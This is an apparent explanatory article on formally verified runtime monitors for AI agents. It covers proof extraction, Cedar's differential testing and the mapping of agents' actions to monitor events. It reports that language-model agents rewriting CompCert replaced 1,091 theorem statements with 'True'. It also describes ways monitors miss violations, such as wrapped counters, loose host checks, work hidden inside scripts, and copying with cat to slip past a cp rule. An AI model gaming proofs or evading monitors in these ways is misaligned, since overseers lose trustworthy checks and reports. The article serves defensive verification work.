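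Attempts to make the extracted program faster carry a subtler risk. By default, Rocq turns a natural number into a chain with one link per unit, so 1,000 takes a thousand links. Developers often instruct the translator to use OCaml's machine integers instead, which can overflow. No theorem fails, because the instruction takes effect after the proof. Substituting a library's hash table for a mathematical set carries the same kind of risk. In Isabelle, developers can prove that the replacement data structure represents the original set, which is safer but takes more proof work.

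Dafny was designed for writing programs that run, so deriving Python code from it is more direct. Moon and Varshney added executable Dafny methods below the concrete system in their refinement proof. Dafny checks that the methods refine that system, and its compiler then translates them into Python. Dafny and Python both have unlimited integers, so a step counter behaves the same after translation.

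In the compiled Python, the procedure that stands for the language model becomes a call to a small hand-written module, which gets the next action from a function the deployer supplies. Moon and Varshney trust these two pieces of code, and the parser that reads the language model's raw output, only to return a value of type Action. Dafny enforces types before a program runs, but Python does not, so returning the right type depends on the people who write the code.

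In a further test, the compiled program received a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions and recorded only permitted events. This is modest evidence about the compiler, because a handful of action sequences cannot exercise every path through it.

Each run of Moon and Varshney's pipeline used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is affordable for a small framework. The larger burden is probably that the company has to replace the program its engineers know with the compiled one, and make every later change in Dafny.

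### Proving each generated program equivalent to its source

Proving a whole compiler correct takes years. Translation validation takes less work because it leaves the compiler unproved and checks each program the compiler produces. A mistake the compiler makes on some other program doesn't affect the one being checked.

CopilotVerifier applies this idea to runtime monitors. Engineers at Galois and NASA first described it in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)* (Scott, Dodds and colleagues, 2023), and *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer account. It works on monitors written in Copilot, a language that NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers. A Copilot monitor consists of streams, sequences with one value for each time step. When a chosen true-or-false stream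 becomes true, the monitor calls a trigger, a function that the surrounding software supplies. Copilot's compiler turns the streams into C.

The payroll monitor fits this pattern. Let readSecretₙ and sendOutₙ be true when the event at step n is a secret read or a send to an unapproved host. The source, with the original bit, is:

- b₀ = false
- bₙ₊₁ = bₙ or readSecretₙ
- call block at step n if sendOutₙ and bₙ

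The generated C would keep the current value of `b` in a single-cell array. At each step, a function calls `block` if `sendOut` and the cell are both true. It then sets the cell to the logical OR of its current value and `readSecret`. To show that the two programs behave identically, CopilotVerifier must establish the following.

- At the start, the cell equals b₀. Both are false.
- If the cell equals bₙ before a step, it equals bₙ₊₁ afterwards. The verifier gives both the same unknown value x, runs one step of each program, and gets "x or readSecret" from both.
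- Both programs call block in the same circumstances, here when sendOut and x are both true.

By induction, the programs agree at every step. This relation is a bisimulation, meaning that each program can match every step of the other. It is stricter than the refinement used for PocketFlow, which requires a match only for the concrete system's steps.

Many monitors need more than the latest value. For a stream s whose last k values matter, the C program uses a ring buffer, an array buf of length k with an index idx that returns to the start after reaching the end. The relation then becomes:

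s(n + i) = buf[(idx + i) mod k] for every i from 0 to k − 1

CopilotVerifier compiles the C program with Clang, a widely used C compiler, into an intermediate form called LLVM bitcode. A tool named Crucible runs the bitcode with symbols in place of numbers and produces a formula for each result. A second library does the same for the Copilot source, and an SMT solver checks that the formulas agree. In one example, a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures, the solver had to prove five statements about the start and 44 about a step, 30 of them about array indexes staying within bounds.

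Scott and colleagues found several faults in Copilot when they ran the verifier on its test suite. Some made the C program access memory unsafely. In others, the compiler generated incorrect C or gave an operation a different meaning from the one it had in Copilot. For example, signum, which returns the sign of a number, should return 0 for 0, but the C version returned 1. Copilot's developers have fixed all the reported faults. NASA was already using the compiler when these faults were found, which is a good argument for checking generated code instead of trusting its generator.

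The verifier would not necessarily catch the wrapping counter. Copilot's numbers already have fixed sizes, so an unsigned 8-bit counter wraps to 0 in the source as well as in the C program. The two programs are equivalent, and both leak the payroll. If the counter is a signed 32-bit number, C leaves the result of an overflow undefined, and the verifier's default mode rejects any program where this could happen. The user can avoid the rejection by declaring that n always stays below its maximum, but the verifier assumes this without proving it.

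The user may need such declarations even for facts that look obvious. In one of the researchers' examples, a monitor indexes an array of length two with a stream that alternates between 1 and 0. The index is always valid, but CopilotVerifier starts each step from arbitrary values and does not infer that only 0 and 1 can occur. Floating-point arithmetic can also make a proof fail, because by default the verifier checks only that both programs apply the same operations in the same order. If Clang computes 150/255 at compile time and the Copilot source does not, the proof fails even though the results are the same.

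Clang replaces arrays of length one, such as the one in the payroll monitor, with simple variables at every optimisation setting above the lowest. This breaks CopilotVerifier's method of matching streams to arrays, so the tool always checks unoptimised code, and users who deploy an optimised version have to trust Clang's optimiser. They also have to trust Crucible's description of LLVM, the library's description of Copilot, and the SMT solver, and they have to trust the trigger functions not to alter the monitor's memory.

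For an agent, the larger omission would be the host check. Copilot's values are numbers, truth values, and structures and arrays made from them, so a programmer would most naturally compare host names in separate C code that sets sendOut. The proof would not cover that code, so it would not rule out a faulty comparison that accepts badexample.com.

This approach takes little work compared with a verified compiler. The team finished the project in just under a year, writing 1,854 lines of code for the verifier and adding 871 lines to an existing library. The proof is done before deployment, so it adds nothing to the running time. According to Copilot's documentation on Hackage, the generated C runs in constant memory and time. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown verified monitors on drones, where they warned of dangerous flight mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS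 signal. The safety argument for those flights combined the proof with randomised tests of crashes, running time and memory use.

### A chain of proofs down to machine code

*VeriPhy* removes the compiler from the trusted base. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built it for robots and vehicles, where an unproved program steers and a proved monitor checks each decision. An AI agent and its monitor have much the same relationship.

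Their example is a robot in a corridor. Let d be its distance from the nearest obstacle, V its maximum speed, and ε the longest time between two decisions. The robot travels at most εV before it can decide again, so it may keep driving if d ≥ εV. If the steering program proposes a new speed v⁺, the central condition in the monitor is:

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0

If the condition fails, the monitor discards the proposal and stops the robot. A second check compares successive sensor readings with the physical model, because the safety proof applies only if the robot moves as the model predicts.

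First, people prove the model safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physics. VeriPhy then uses that proof to generate the monitor and a second proof that the monitor keeps the robot safe. The last stage translates the monitor into CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct, and compiles it to machine code for ARM or x64 processors.

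The model uses exact real numbers, which a processor cannot store. VeriPhy represents each one as an interval between two machine numbers and proves that the true value always lies inside. If the interval for d is 2.99 to 3.01 metres and εV is 3 metres, the monitor cannot confirm that d ≥ εV, so it stops the robot. Rounding can therefore cause an unnecessary stop but not a collision. If a count could wrap from 255 to 0, this kind of theorem would be false and its proof would fail.

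Bohrer and colleagues still trust the cores of two proof assistants, Isabelle and HOL4, which total about 12,000 lines, and the definitions they carried from one to the other. They also trust a hand-written parser for proofs and the program that solves arithmetic problems, and they assume that the steering program cannot change the monitor's memory. They do not rely on KeYmaera X alone, because a checker verified in Isabelle examines its proofs again.

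The researchers ran the generated monitors on ordinary robot hardware, and *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes follow-up work that supports a wider range of models. A payroll monitor doesn't model physics, so its chain could be shorter, but few companies employ people who can work with a verified compiler and the proof assistant behind it, which would still be necessary. For most agents, a fault in a well-tested compiler is also a much smaller danger than a fault in the rule or the wrapper code.

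### Proving the production code directly

A company that has already written its monitor in Rust may prefer to verify that program, so that its engineers can keep the language, libraries and speed they are used to. Three tools verify Rust code in quite different ways.

In Verus, programmers write specifications and proof hints beside the code, and an SMT solver checks them before the program is compiled. For the payroll monitor, the programmer could specify that n is above 0 exactly when the agent has read a secret file. Verus also requires a proof that n + 1 fits in the space allotted to n, so it would reject the 8-bit counter. The programmer could fix this by stopping the count at 255. The total shown to the auditor would then be too low after a long run, but n would never return to 0.

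Aeneas translates a Rust program into mathematical functions in a proof assistant such as Lean, where people prove theorems about them. The translation depends on Rust's rules about which part of a program may change a piece of data. Aeneas does not cover code marked "unsafe", which can break those rules.

Kani takes the least skill to use. It is a model checker, so it automatically examines all inputs up to a certain size. The programmer can have it start from any state in which the invariant holds, process one event, and check that the invariant still holds. If the specification requires an exact match with example.com, Kani can expose the faulty host name comparison with a limit of only 12 characters, the length of xexample.com. A check with that limit gives no assurance about longer names, and by default Kani follows each loop only for a limited number of repetitions. Amazon's engineers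 have used Kani on parts of Firecracker, the software that isolates virtual machines in its cloud services.

Each tool has its own account of what Rust code means, and people have to trust that account, any solver the tool uses, and the Rust compiler. They also have to trust the specifications of library code. Verus, for example, assumes its specifications for Rust's standard hash table, including that equal keys behave as equal. If a programmer wrongly assumed this about case-insensitive file names, the proof would still be valid, but the monitor would let through actions it should block.

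Direct proof adds no run-time overhead, but people have to maintain the proofs as the code changes. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VERINA* that SMT solvers behave as black boxes, which can make proofs in tools such as Verus brittle and hard to debug. A harmless edit to the monitor may stop the solver from finding a proof it found before.

### Policy code written by a language model

A language model could do much of this work. In VeriGuard, which Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues presented in 2025, a language model turns a request for protection into a precise specification and then writes a policy function to meet it. The system tests the function and passes it to a verifier. If the verifier rejects it, the model tries again. Once the verifier accepts a version, that function checks each action the agent proposes, and these checks don't require running the model or the verifier.

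Whether this is practical depends on how often models can produce code with a proof that passes. Ye and colleagues measured this in 2025 with 189 small programming tasks in Lean. OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model they tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but its proofs succeeded for only 4.9%. The best model trained for theorem proving had a proof success rate of 11.2%. With up to 64 rounds of corrections based on Lean's error messages, the highest proof success rate was 20.1%.

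The proofs that Claude Opus 4.6 completed in the CLEVER audit suggest that those figures are now out of date. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but current models can probably complete proofs for a short policy function. VeriGuard's method also tolerates failure well, since a rejected attempt only wastes time.

The order of difficulty in the 2025 results is a misleading guide to risk, because the verifier catches bad proofs but not bad specifications. A bad specification is more dangerous if the system writes a new policy for every task, because people are unlikely to read each specification. The danger increases further if the model has already read material that an attacker could have planted.

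### Calling the prover on every action

All the methods so far finish their proofs before the agent acts. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, which calls Lean each time a financial agent tries to act.

A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as a ban on trades worth more than 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean. When the agent proposes a trade, a program called the orchestrator intercepts it, looks up the current capital, and formulates the conjecture that the trade obeys the rule. Lean tries to prove the conjecture. If the proof succeeds, the order goes to the market. Otherwise, the system blocks it.

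For an order of $150,000 by a firm with $2 million available, the statement to prove is:

150,000 ≤ 0.1 × 2,000,000

The proof covers a comparison of two numbers, which any program can do. It does not cover the doubtful parts, which are whether Aristotle translated the rule correctly and whether the orchestrator supplied the right figures. Rashie acknowledges the translation problem and describes how an attacker might get a forbidden action translated into a permitted symbol, which Lean would then approve. For the payroll rule, the conjecture would be "n = 0 or h ∈ Approved", with n supplied by the orchestrator. If the counter had wrapped to 0, Lean would prove the conjecture and the agent would be allowed to leak the file.

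Each conjecture also concerns a single action, so an agent could commit most of the firm's capital through a series of orders that each pass, unless the rule counts earlier orders and the orchestrator tracks their total correctly. Tether's invariants, by contrast, hold for every sequence of actions.

Rashie claims a delay of microseconds but gives no measurement of the protocol. The figure of 5 microseconds comes from Amazon and is the average time that Cedar's Lean model takes to evaluate a test input, which means running a function, not finding or checking a proof. Rashie argues that the slow work of producing proofs is done in advance, when the firm sets up its policy. But each trade has new numbers, so it produces a new statement that needs its own proof. Lean may well find a proof quickly for a simple inequality, but nobody has published the time for this system.

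The protocol labels an action "refuted" when Lean has merely failed to prove that it complies. Blocking the action is still the safe choice, but Rashie wants to turn failed proofs into the explanations that lenders legally owe to people they reject, so an applicant could receive a false reason. The system could avoid this by giving a reason only after proving that the action breaks the rule.

For rules like these, it would be simpler to write a function that checks an action and prove once that every action it approves complies with the rule. Running that function requires no proof search and gives the same assurance about each action as calling a prover at run time. Calling a prover makes more sense when no fixed function can decide the question, for example when an agent submits a long program and has to show that the program is safe.

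The table leaves out three things that every route relies on: the rule, the hand-written code that supplies events, and the machine underneath.

| Route | Example | What else people have to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the proved definition | Tether | Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime | Running Lean in deployment |
| Compile it to another language | VeriMon, PocketFlow | The proof tool, the translator, any substituted data types, and the OCaml or Python system | Adopting the generated program |
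| Check each generated program | CopilotVerifier | The SMT solver, the descriptions of Copilot and LLVM, Clang, and the user's declarations | Building the verifier; rewriting monitors that it cannot prove |
| Prove a chain to machine code | VeriPhy | The cores of two proof assistants, definitions carried between them, a proof parser, an arithmetic solver, and memory isolation | Expertise in several provers |
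| Prove the production code | Kani on Firecracker | The tool's account of Rust, its solver, assumptions about libraries, and the Rust compiler | Maintaining proofs as the code changes |
| Have a language model write verified policy code | VeriGuard | The verifier, the system that runs the code, and the model's specification | Reviewing each specification |
| Call the prover on every action | Lean-Agent Protocol | Lean, Aristotle's translation, and the orchestrator's conjectures and figures | A proof for every action, with unknown delay |

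## Testing separately written code against the proved model

Every route in the table requires a company to run, generate or prove its monitor with tools that few engineers know. A company can avoid this by keeping two programs. One is a small, readable model in a proof assistant, used to prove the theorems. The other is production code, which engineers write separately in whatever language suits them. In differential testing, a test program gives both the same inputs, often millions of them, and reports every input on which their outputs differ. Testers treat each difference as a fault in one of the two programs.

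For the payroll monitor, the test program might generate the trace read(payroll.csv), send(badexample.com). The model blocks the send. If the production code checks only that the host name ends in "example.com", it allows the send, and the engineers find the fault before an agent uses it. The tests are evidence that the production code behaves like the proved model, but only on inputs like those the test program tried.

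### Cedar's model and proofs

Engineers at Amazon Web Services build the authorisation language Cedar this way. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) calls the process verification-guided development.

An application sends Cedar a request that states who wants to do what to which resource. Cedar's evaluator decides whether the request satisfies a given policy, and its authorizer combines the results. The authorizer allows a request that satisfies at least one "permit" policy and no "forbid" policy, and denies every other request. If evaluating a policy causes an error, for example because the policy misspells an attribute name, the authorizer ignores that policy, so a forbid policy with this mistake would not block any request. To prevent this, Cedar's validator checks policies in advance against a schema, which describes the application's data and actions.

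The team wrote these three components twice, as a model in Lean and as production code in Rust. The table gives lines of code.

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Rust code | Rust tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | – | – |
| Parser | – | – | 4,114 | 3,599 |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 | 7,061 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 | 9,798 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 | 20,458 |

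The Rust code is more than nine times as long as the model, or about seven times as long without the parser, which turns policy text into data and has no model. The Rust code also contains optimisations and error messages that the model doesn't need.

The team proved seven properties of the model.

- Cedar denies any request that satisfies a forbid policy.
- It denies any request that satisfies no permit policy.
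- If it allows a request, the request satisfies some permit policy.
- Reordering or duplicating policies changes no decision.
- For speed, Cedar can evaluate only the policies relevant to a request, and the decision is the same as with all of them.
- If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it never causes a type error, provided that the request and data match the schema.
- Every function terminates.

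The two statements about permit policies are logically equivalent because Cedar has only two possible decisions. The validator accounts for 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof.

The team considered deploying C code generated from the Lean model, which would have removed the need for a second program. The Lean authorizer was also faster than the Rust one in the tests, with a median of 6 microseconds per input compared with 10. The objections were that few developers know Lean, that it lacks many useful libraries, and that an engineer tracing a failure through generated C would need to know both languages. C also doesn't protect against memory errors, so a bug in Lean's compiler could create a security hole.

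The team also decided against proving the Rust code directly. Disselkoen and colleagues judged in 2024 that tools such as Kani, Aeneas and Verus could not handle much of Rust's standard library, accepted only certain styles of code, and sometimes failed on large programs. Engineers would probably have had to rewrite code in unnatural ways at each release to keep the proofs working. The team expected these trade-offs to change as the tools improve.

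### Generating useful inputs

Differential testing depends heavily on how the test program generates its inputs. If it generates a policy, the data and a request independently, the policy will usually refer to things the data do not contain. Most tests then end in an error and exercise little except error handling.

Cedar's main generator first creates a schema, then data that fit the schema, then policies and requests that refer to those data. These policies rarely cause type errors, so the team added another generator whose policies refer to existing data but may combine them incorrectly, for example by comparing a number with a name.

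The generators run under cargo-fuzz, a fuzzer (a program that feeds another program automatically generated inputs). It prioritises inputs that reach code no earlier input has reached. The main generator still reached deeper into the code and found bugs faster than the second, so the team kept both. They had hoped that prioritising these inputs would steer the second generator towards well-formed policies and make the main one unnecessary.

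Running every line of the code was not enough either. In a typical run, 35.5% of the conditions from the main generator were simply "true" or "false", so a third of the tests did little to test how Cedar evaluates conditions. Another generator, which builds expressions of every type, reduced the share to 9.7%.

Every day, the team tests each combination of property and generator for six hours on four virtual processors, which produces millions of inputs for most combinations. Disselkoen and colleagues chose six hours arbitrarily, but by then the tests have almost stopped reaching new code. The team also saves a reduced set of inputs and reruns it as part of its regular tests, which has caught bugs in new features before the daily run.

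The payroll monitor's host check needs the same care. If the test program builds host names from random letters, digits, dots and hyphens, each character has 38 possible values. The chance that a long enough name ends in the 11 characters of example.com is then 1 in 38¹¹, or about 1 in 240 million billion, so the tests would almost certainly miss the faulty check. A generator that adds letters to the front of approved names would find it almost immediately.

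For components that have no model to compare with, the team uses property-based testing, which checks that a program's outputs satisfy a general rule. To test the parser, for example, the test program generates a policy, prints it as text, parses the text, and checks that the result matches the original.

### Faults that Cedar's team found and missed

Work on the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator. One was that the validator could run forever, which the team discovered while writing the termination proof that Lean requires for a recursive function. The team found the other three while trying to prove that accepted policies cause no type errors.

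Testing found 21 more.

| Test | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Rust and Lean authorizers agree | 6 |
| Rust and Lean validators agree | 4 |
| Printing and reparsing a policy preserves it | 6 |
| Printing, reformatting and reparsing a policy preserves it | 2 |
| Accepted policies cause no type errors | 3 |

Just under half of the bugs came from comparing the Rust code with the model. The other 11 came from property-based tests, so a team with no formal model could have found them too. The three bugs in the last row were found before the proof of that row's property was complete. Testing a property before proving it takes little effort and can keep a team from trying to prove something false.

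An early, unreleased version of Cedar could return the length of a string, and the two programs computed it differently. A length can count bytes, code points (the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters) or the characters a reader sees. An "é" is one visible character but can consist of two code points and three bytes. Nobody had settled what "length" meant, so neither program was clearly wrong, and the team removed the feature.

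Several disagreements concerned IP addresses. The Rust code accepted octal (base-8) numbers, and the model did not. A program that reads octal takes 010.0.0.1 to mean 8.0.0.1, while one that reads decimal takes it to mean 10.0.0.1, which is a different machine. In another case the error was in the model, which rejected the valid address "::". All seven theorems held despite this mistake, since none of them specifies which addresses are valid.

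One of the parser tests showed that Cedar sometimes left out brackets when it printed a negation. This can turn "not (a and b)" into "not a and b", which Cedar would parse as "(not a) and b".

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. They fall into three groups of three.

- Rare inputs: the tests did not find the validator that could run forever, an invalid decimal number that the evaluator accepted, or a mistake in the evaluator's `in` operation, which checks whether something belongs to a group.
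- Malformed inputs: the generators produce only grammatical policies and schemas. They therefore missed malformed policies that crashed the parser, others that it wrongly accepted, and schemas with unknown attributes.
- Untested functions: three bugs were in functions that no test called, such as the conversion of policies to JSON.

The `in` bug is the most worrying for anyone building a monitor this way. Policies use `in` constantly, and the daily tests compared the evaluator's model with the production code, but those tests failed to generate an input that exposed the bug.

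### Cedar as a monitor for agents

An Amazon service that uses Cedar to check agents' tool calls became generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts the traffic between agents and tools and evaluates each request before allowing or denying it. With a policy engine attached, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits.

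According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, policies can rely on the user's identity because it comes from a signed token that the language model cannot alter. The model supplies the arguments of a tool call, such as the size of a refund, so a policy has to limit them. When an agent asks for a list of tools, the gateway leaves out those that the current policies would always deny.

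Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, so neither its proofs nor its tests cover the code that sets the payroll rule's flag, session.readSecret.

The policy itself can also be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds may be "$500 or less", but the policy requires the amount to be below 500. The model and the production code would both deny a refund of exactly $500, so differential testing would never report the error.

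Since 2024, Amazon has extended the method to the tools that analyse policies, which use a symbolic compiler to translate policies into formulas for an SMT solver. The team was still writing the Lean model of the compiler in 2024. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes the finished model and its proof. Modelling the compiler and related components took 158 hours, and the proofs took 505. An earlier attempt in Dafny had produced about 8,000 lines of proof for only part of the language and was hard to maintain. Developers later rewrote the analyses in Rust for a service that now runs in production, and they test the Rust version against the Lean version every day.

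Torlak reports that when Cedar gained dates and durations, updating the model of the language took 26 working days and updating the symbolic compiler took another eight. For enumerated types, the model took three days and the compiler a few minutes. A company that copies this method has to add each new feature twice, once in the production code and once in the model.

Differential testing also leaves out the code that passes requests to the engine. CedarJava lets Java programs call the Rust engine by sending it requests in JSON. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the JSON key `__entity` marks a reference to an entity such as a user or a group, but CedarJava did not stop ordinary data from using that key. If an application let outsiders choose the keys, an attacker could make the engine treat plain data as an entity reference. The entry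 rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10, and newer versions fix the fault. OSV's *CVE-2026-55773* (2026) records a second fault, which let attackers insert Cedar expressions through text that CedarJava failed to escape.

Both faults would remain even if the Rust engine and the Lean model agreed on every request, because the engine received the wrong request. A company that calls Cedar from Java to check an agent's tool calls should be especially careful, since a language model may choose the field names as well as the values.

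### The bound from a million agreeing tests

Suppose n tests produce no disagreement. Let p be the true share of inputs on which the two programs disagree, among inputs of the kind the generator produces. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n agree is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

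p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate.

| Tests with no disagreement | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 70,000 | 43 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 in a billion |

A million clean tests are therefore compatible with an error rate of three wrong decisions per million. At that rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 tool calls a day could see one wrong decision about every 33 days, if those calls resemble the tests. Some would only block a harmless action, but others could let a leak through.

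The 3/n formula assumes that each test is an independent random draw. Cedar's fuzzer chooses inputs partly based on the effects of earlier ones, which helps it find bugs but means that the formula does not strictly apply. Engineers who want to quote the bound need a separate batch of independent random tests, run on the version they intend to deploy.

The bound is also weaker for any particular kind of input. If 35.5% of a million tests have a condition that is simply "true" or "false", only 645,000 test any other condition, and the bound for those is about 4.7 in a million. If only 100 of the million contain a host name that resembles an approved one, the bound for such names is 3%.

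The rate hardly matters when an attacker chooses the input. Badexample.com may be one name in 240 million billion, but an attacker who guesses how the check works can register it and use it every time. A proof about the model covers this input along with all others, but tests of the production code cover it only if somebody thought to generate it.

Testing a monitor with memory requires long traces as well as varied ones. If the test program never generates traces longer than 100 events, even a billion tests will not expose an 8-bit counter that returns to 0 after 256 secret reads. The engineers could instead start some tests with the count at 255, so that one secret read followed by a send exposes the bug.

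### Planting faults to test the tests

When tests report no disagreement, either the programs agree or the tests cannot detect the difference. Engineers can check the tests by planting a fault and seeing whether they detect it. For the payroll monitor, they could replace the exact host comparison with a check of the name's ending, or shrink the counter to 8 bits. If the tests still pass, the test generator needs to be changed to produce inputs that expose the fault.

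*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used planted faults on a much larger program. CompCert is a C compiler with a Rocq proof that compiled programs behave as their source code requires. Language-model agents directed by one researcher rewrote its verified core in Lean in about six weeks. The Lean version has its own correctness proof, but no theorem connects it to the original, so the researchers compared the two by testing.

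Wang and colleagues compared what the compiled programs print and also the intermediate code, the form a program takes partway through compilation, after each of nine stages. Comparing only the printed output would have been a weak test, because if the Lean compiler missed some optimisations, its programs would be slower but still print the right answers. With optimisation switched on, the two compilers produced identical intermediate code at every stage for all 18,807 programs compared. The researchers also ran 202 functions from both versions on 37.4 million inputs and got identical results.

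They then planted a fault in one stage at a time and ran 180 programs through each faulty compiler.

| Planted fault | Programs that exposed it, of 180 |
|---|---|
| Instructions numbered in reverse | 179 |
| Unused definitions kept | 72 |
| Wrong test for functions called only once | 70 |
| Slightly altered rule for arranging branches | 55 |
| Useless writes to memory kept | 43 |
| Too much forgotten after each write to memory | 39 |
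| Conditions not simplified | 27 |

The tests detected all these faults, always at the stage where the researchers had planted them. Every program exposed the reversed numbering except one, which ran out of time. Wang and colleagues planted no fault in the stage that handles tail calls (calls that are the last thing a function does), so the experiment doesn't show how well the tests would detect faults there.

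These faults were fairly easy to detect. Even the least visible one affected 15% of the programs, so a test with ten random programs would have missed it only about one time in five, and a test with a few hundred would almost never miss it. The experiment is good evidence that the comparison works, but little evidence that it would catch a fault that affects one program in a million. If the 18,807 programs were a random sample, the 3/n bound would still allow differences in up to about 1.6 of every 10,000 programs.

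Disagreements also take work to interpret. When the researchers compared the final output of compiled programs, they found 37 differences in 22,062 tests. In 35 of them, a program passed data to code from a different compiler, and that code expected a different layout. The other two involved programs whose behaviour the C language leaves undefined. Someone had to investigate the cause of each difference to establish that none was a mistake in the Lean version.

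These tests could not detect some mistakes. The two compilers share a parser and an assembler, so any fault in that code would affect both in the same way. The tests also compare the compilers' behavior, not their theorem statements. During the rewriting, the agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements and similar propositions to "True", which is trivial to prove. The researchers discovered this when they had other agents compare the Lean statements with the Rocq originals.

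### Replaying recorded traces

Engineers can also take test inputs from recordings of the production code running. Each record contains the state before an action, the action, and the state afterwards. For the payroll monitor, a record might show that b was 0, the agent read payroll.csv, and b was still 0 afterwards. Given the same starting state and action, the model sets b to 1, so comparing the two results reveals a fault.

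Recordings of agent traffic need no generator, and they reflect what agents do, so a rate estimated from a random sample of them applies to normal use. But ordinary traffic contains few attacks, so replaying it cannot replace tests designed to find failures. One way to collect recordings before a policy takes effect is the LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon's gateway, which records each decision without enforcing it.

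In *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?*, Dubray (2026) applied the method to his restaurant's payment software, which keeps the cash register, the card terminal and the payment company's records in agreement. He ran the unmodified code through 23 scenarios, such as declined cards and cancelled sales, and recorded 101 steps. A hand-written model gave the same result as the code at every step.

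To check that the replay could detect a mistake, he deleted rules from the model. One rule treats a sale as cancelled if the card is declined while staff are cancelling it. Another treats an approval for less than the full price as a decline. Deleting either rule made three of the 101 steps fail. His first set, with 75 steps from 17 scenarios, contained only one step that would have exposed each deletion, so he had added six scenarios.

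The payment software could be incorrect despite the perfect score, because Dubray wrote his model to describe the existing code, including its mistakes. Cedar's team instead treats its model as the standard and corrects the Rust code to match. Dubray then searched for the mistakes by having a model checker explore every state the model could reach, under assumptions about which messages and operations might fail.

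The audit found seven gaps in how the software handled failures. In the most serious gap, staff cancel a sale before the payment request has reached the terminal, then the request arrives, the customer pays, and the register shows a cancelled sale. In another, the software recorded payments of $16.80 for orders of $21.80 and marked the orders as paid. After Dubray had a patch written and recorded the patched code, the old model failed on exactly the six steps whose behaviour the patch had changed.

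All these recordings came from an emulator, a program that imitates the payment company's service, and the emulator contained the same mistake as the code. If the register sends the same payment request twice, the real service returns an error that includes the identifier of the existing payment. The code looked for the identifier in the wrong part of the message, and the emulator put it there. The software recovered correctly in the tests, but its recovery code could never have run against the real service. Dubray discovered this with a single experiment on the payment company's test system. Recordings of an agent's monitor carry the same risk if the agent uses simulated tools, so at least some of them should come from runs with real tools.

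## Matching the monitor's events to the agent's real actions

A monitor can miss a harmful action even if a company has proved it sound and its production code agrees with the proved model in every test. Both the production code and the model take events as input, and separate code, called the event mapping, produces those events from the agent's real actions. If the agent sends out a payroll file and the mapping produces no event, the monitor can't block the transfer.

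Let r be what the agent did in one run, and let m(r) be the trace of events that the mapping made from it. A soundness theorem shows that if the monitor lets the run through, m(r) satisfies the specification. To conclude that r satisfies it too, the deployer needs a further condition:

if r breaks the rule, then m(r) breaks the rule

Transparency requires the converse, that m(r) breaks the rule only if r does. A proof about the monitor establishes neither condition, because it takes m(r) as given.

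Kekatos and colleagues found two faults of this kind in the script that classified AgentDojo's tools by their names. The script treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, but the names of unrelated Slack tools also contain them. It also classified some read-only tools as approvals or payments. After the correction, the general rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, up from 61.6%, and 29.3% of harmless runs, down from 31.7%.

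The researchers then classified 54 tool names by hand, without looking at detection results, and the script gave the same classification for 47. When they tried four mappings, detection ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and false alarms from 26.0% to 43.9%. A second monitor would not have exposed the faults, because it would have received the same events.

### Tool calls, command text and system calls

Suppose an agent writes a script, report.py, that reads payroll.csv and posts its contents to paste.net. The agent then runs the script through a shell tool with the command `python report.py`. A monitor could observe this at three points.

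| Point of observation | What the monitor receives | Verdict under the payroll rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The agent used the shell tool | allow |
| Command text | The agent ran Python on report.py | allow |
| System calls | A process opened and read payroll.csv, connected to a network address and sent data | block |

Tool calls are the best source when every tool does one thing. A call to an email tool names the recipient and contains the message, whereas the system calls behind it may show only a process sending encrypted data to a mail server. The arguments of each call are important for detecting violations. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the order of tool calls and the values passed between them. On 152 recorded runs, it detected 95.8% of the rule violations. Without the step that extracts arguments such as file paths and options, it detected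 only 63.9%.

VIGIL extracts arguments from common commands and can parse some scripts, but it missed violations inside others. In one run, the policy required an integrity check after the agent wrote an archive and before it deleted the original. The agent ran a single script that did both the writing and the deleting. Neither step appeared as a tool call, so VIGIL had no events it could use to detect the missing check.

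Command text gives more detail than the name of a shell tool, but many different commands can have the same effect. Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with Dogwood, an Amazon language that adds conditions about past events to Cedar. If the agent's only tool is a general shell, a Dogwood rule that depends on an earlier file copy has to specify the exact text of the copying command. An agent can avoid a rule written for `cp` by copying the file with `cat` and a redirection.

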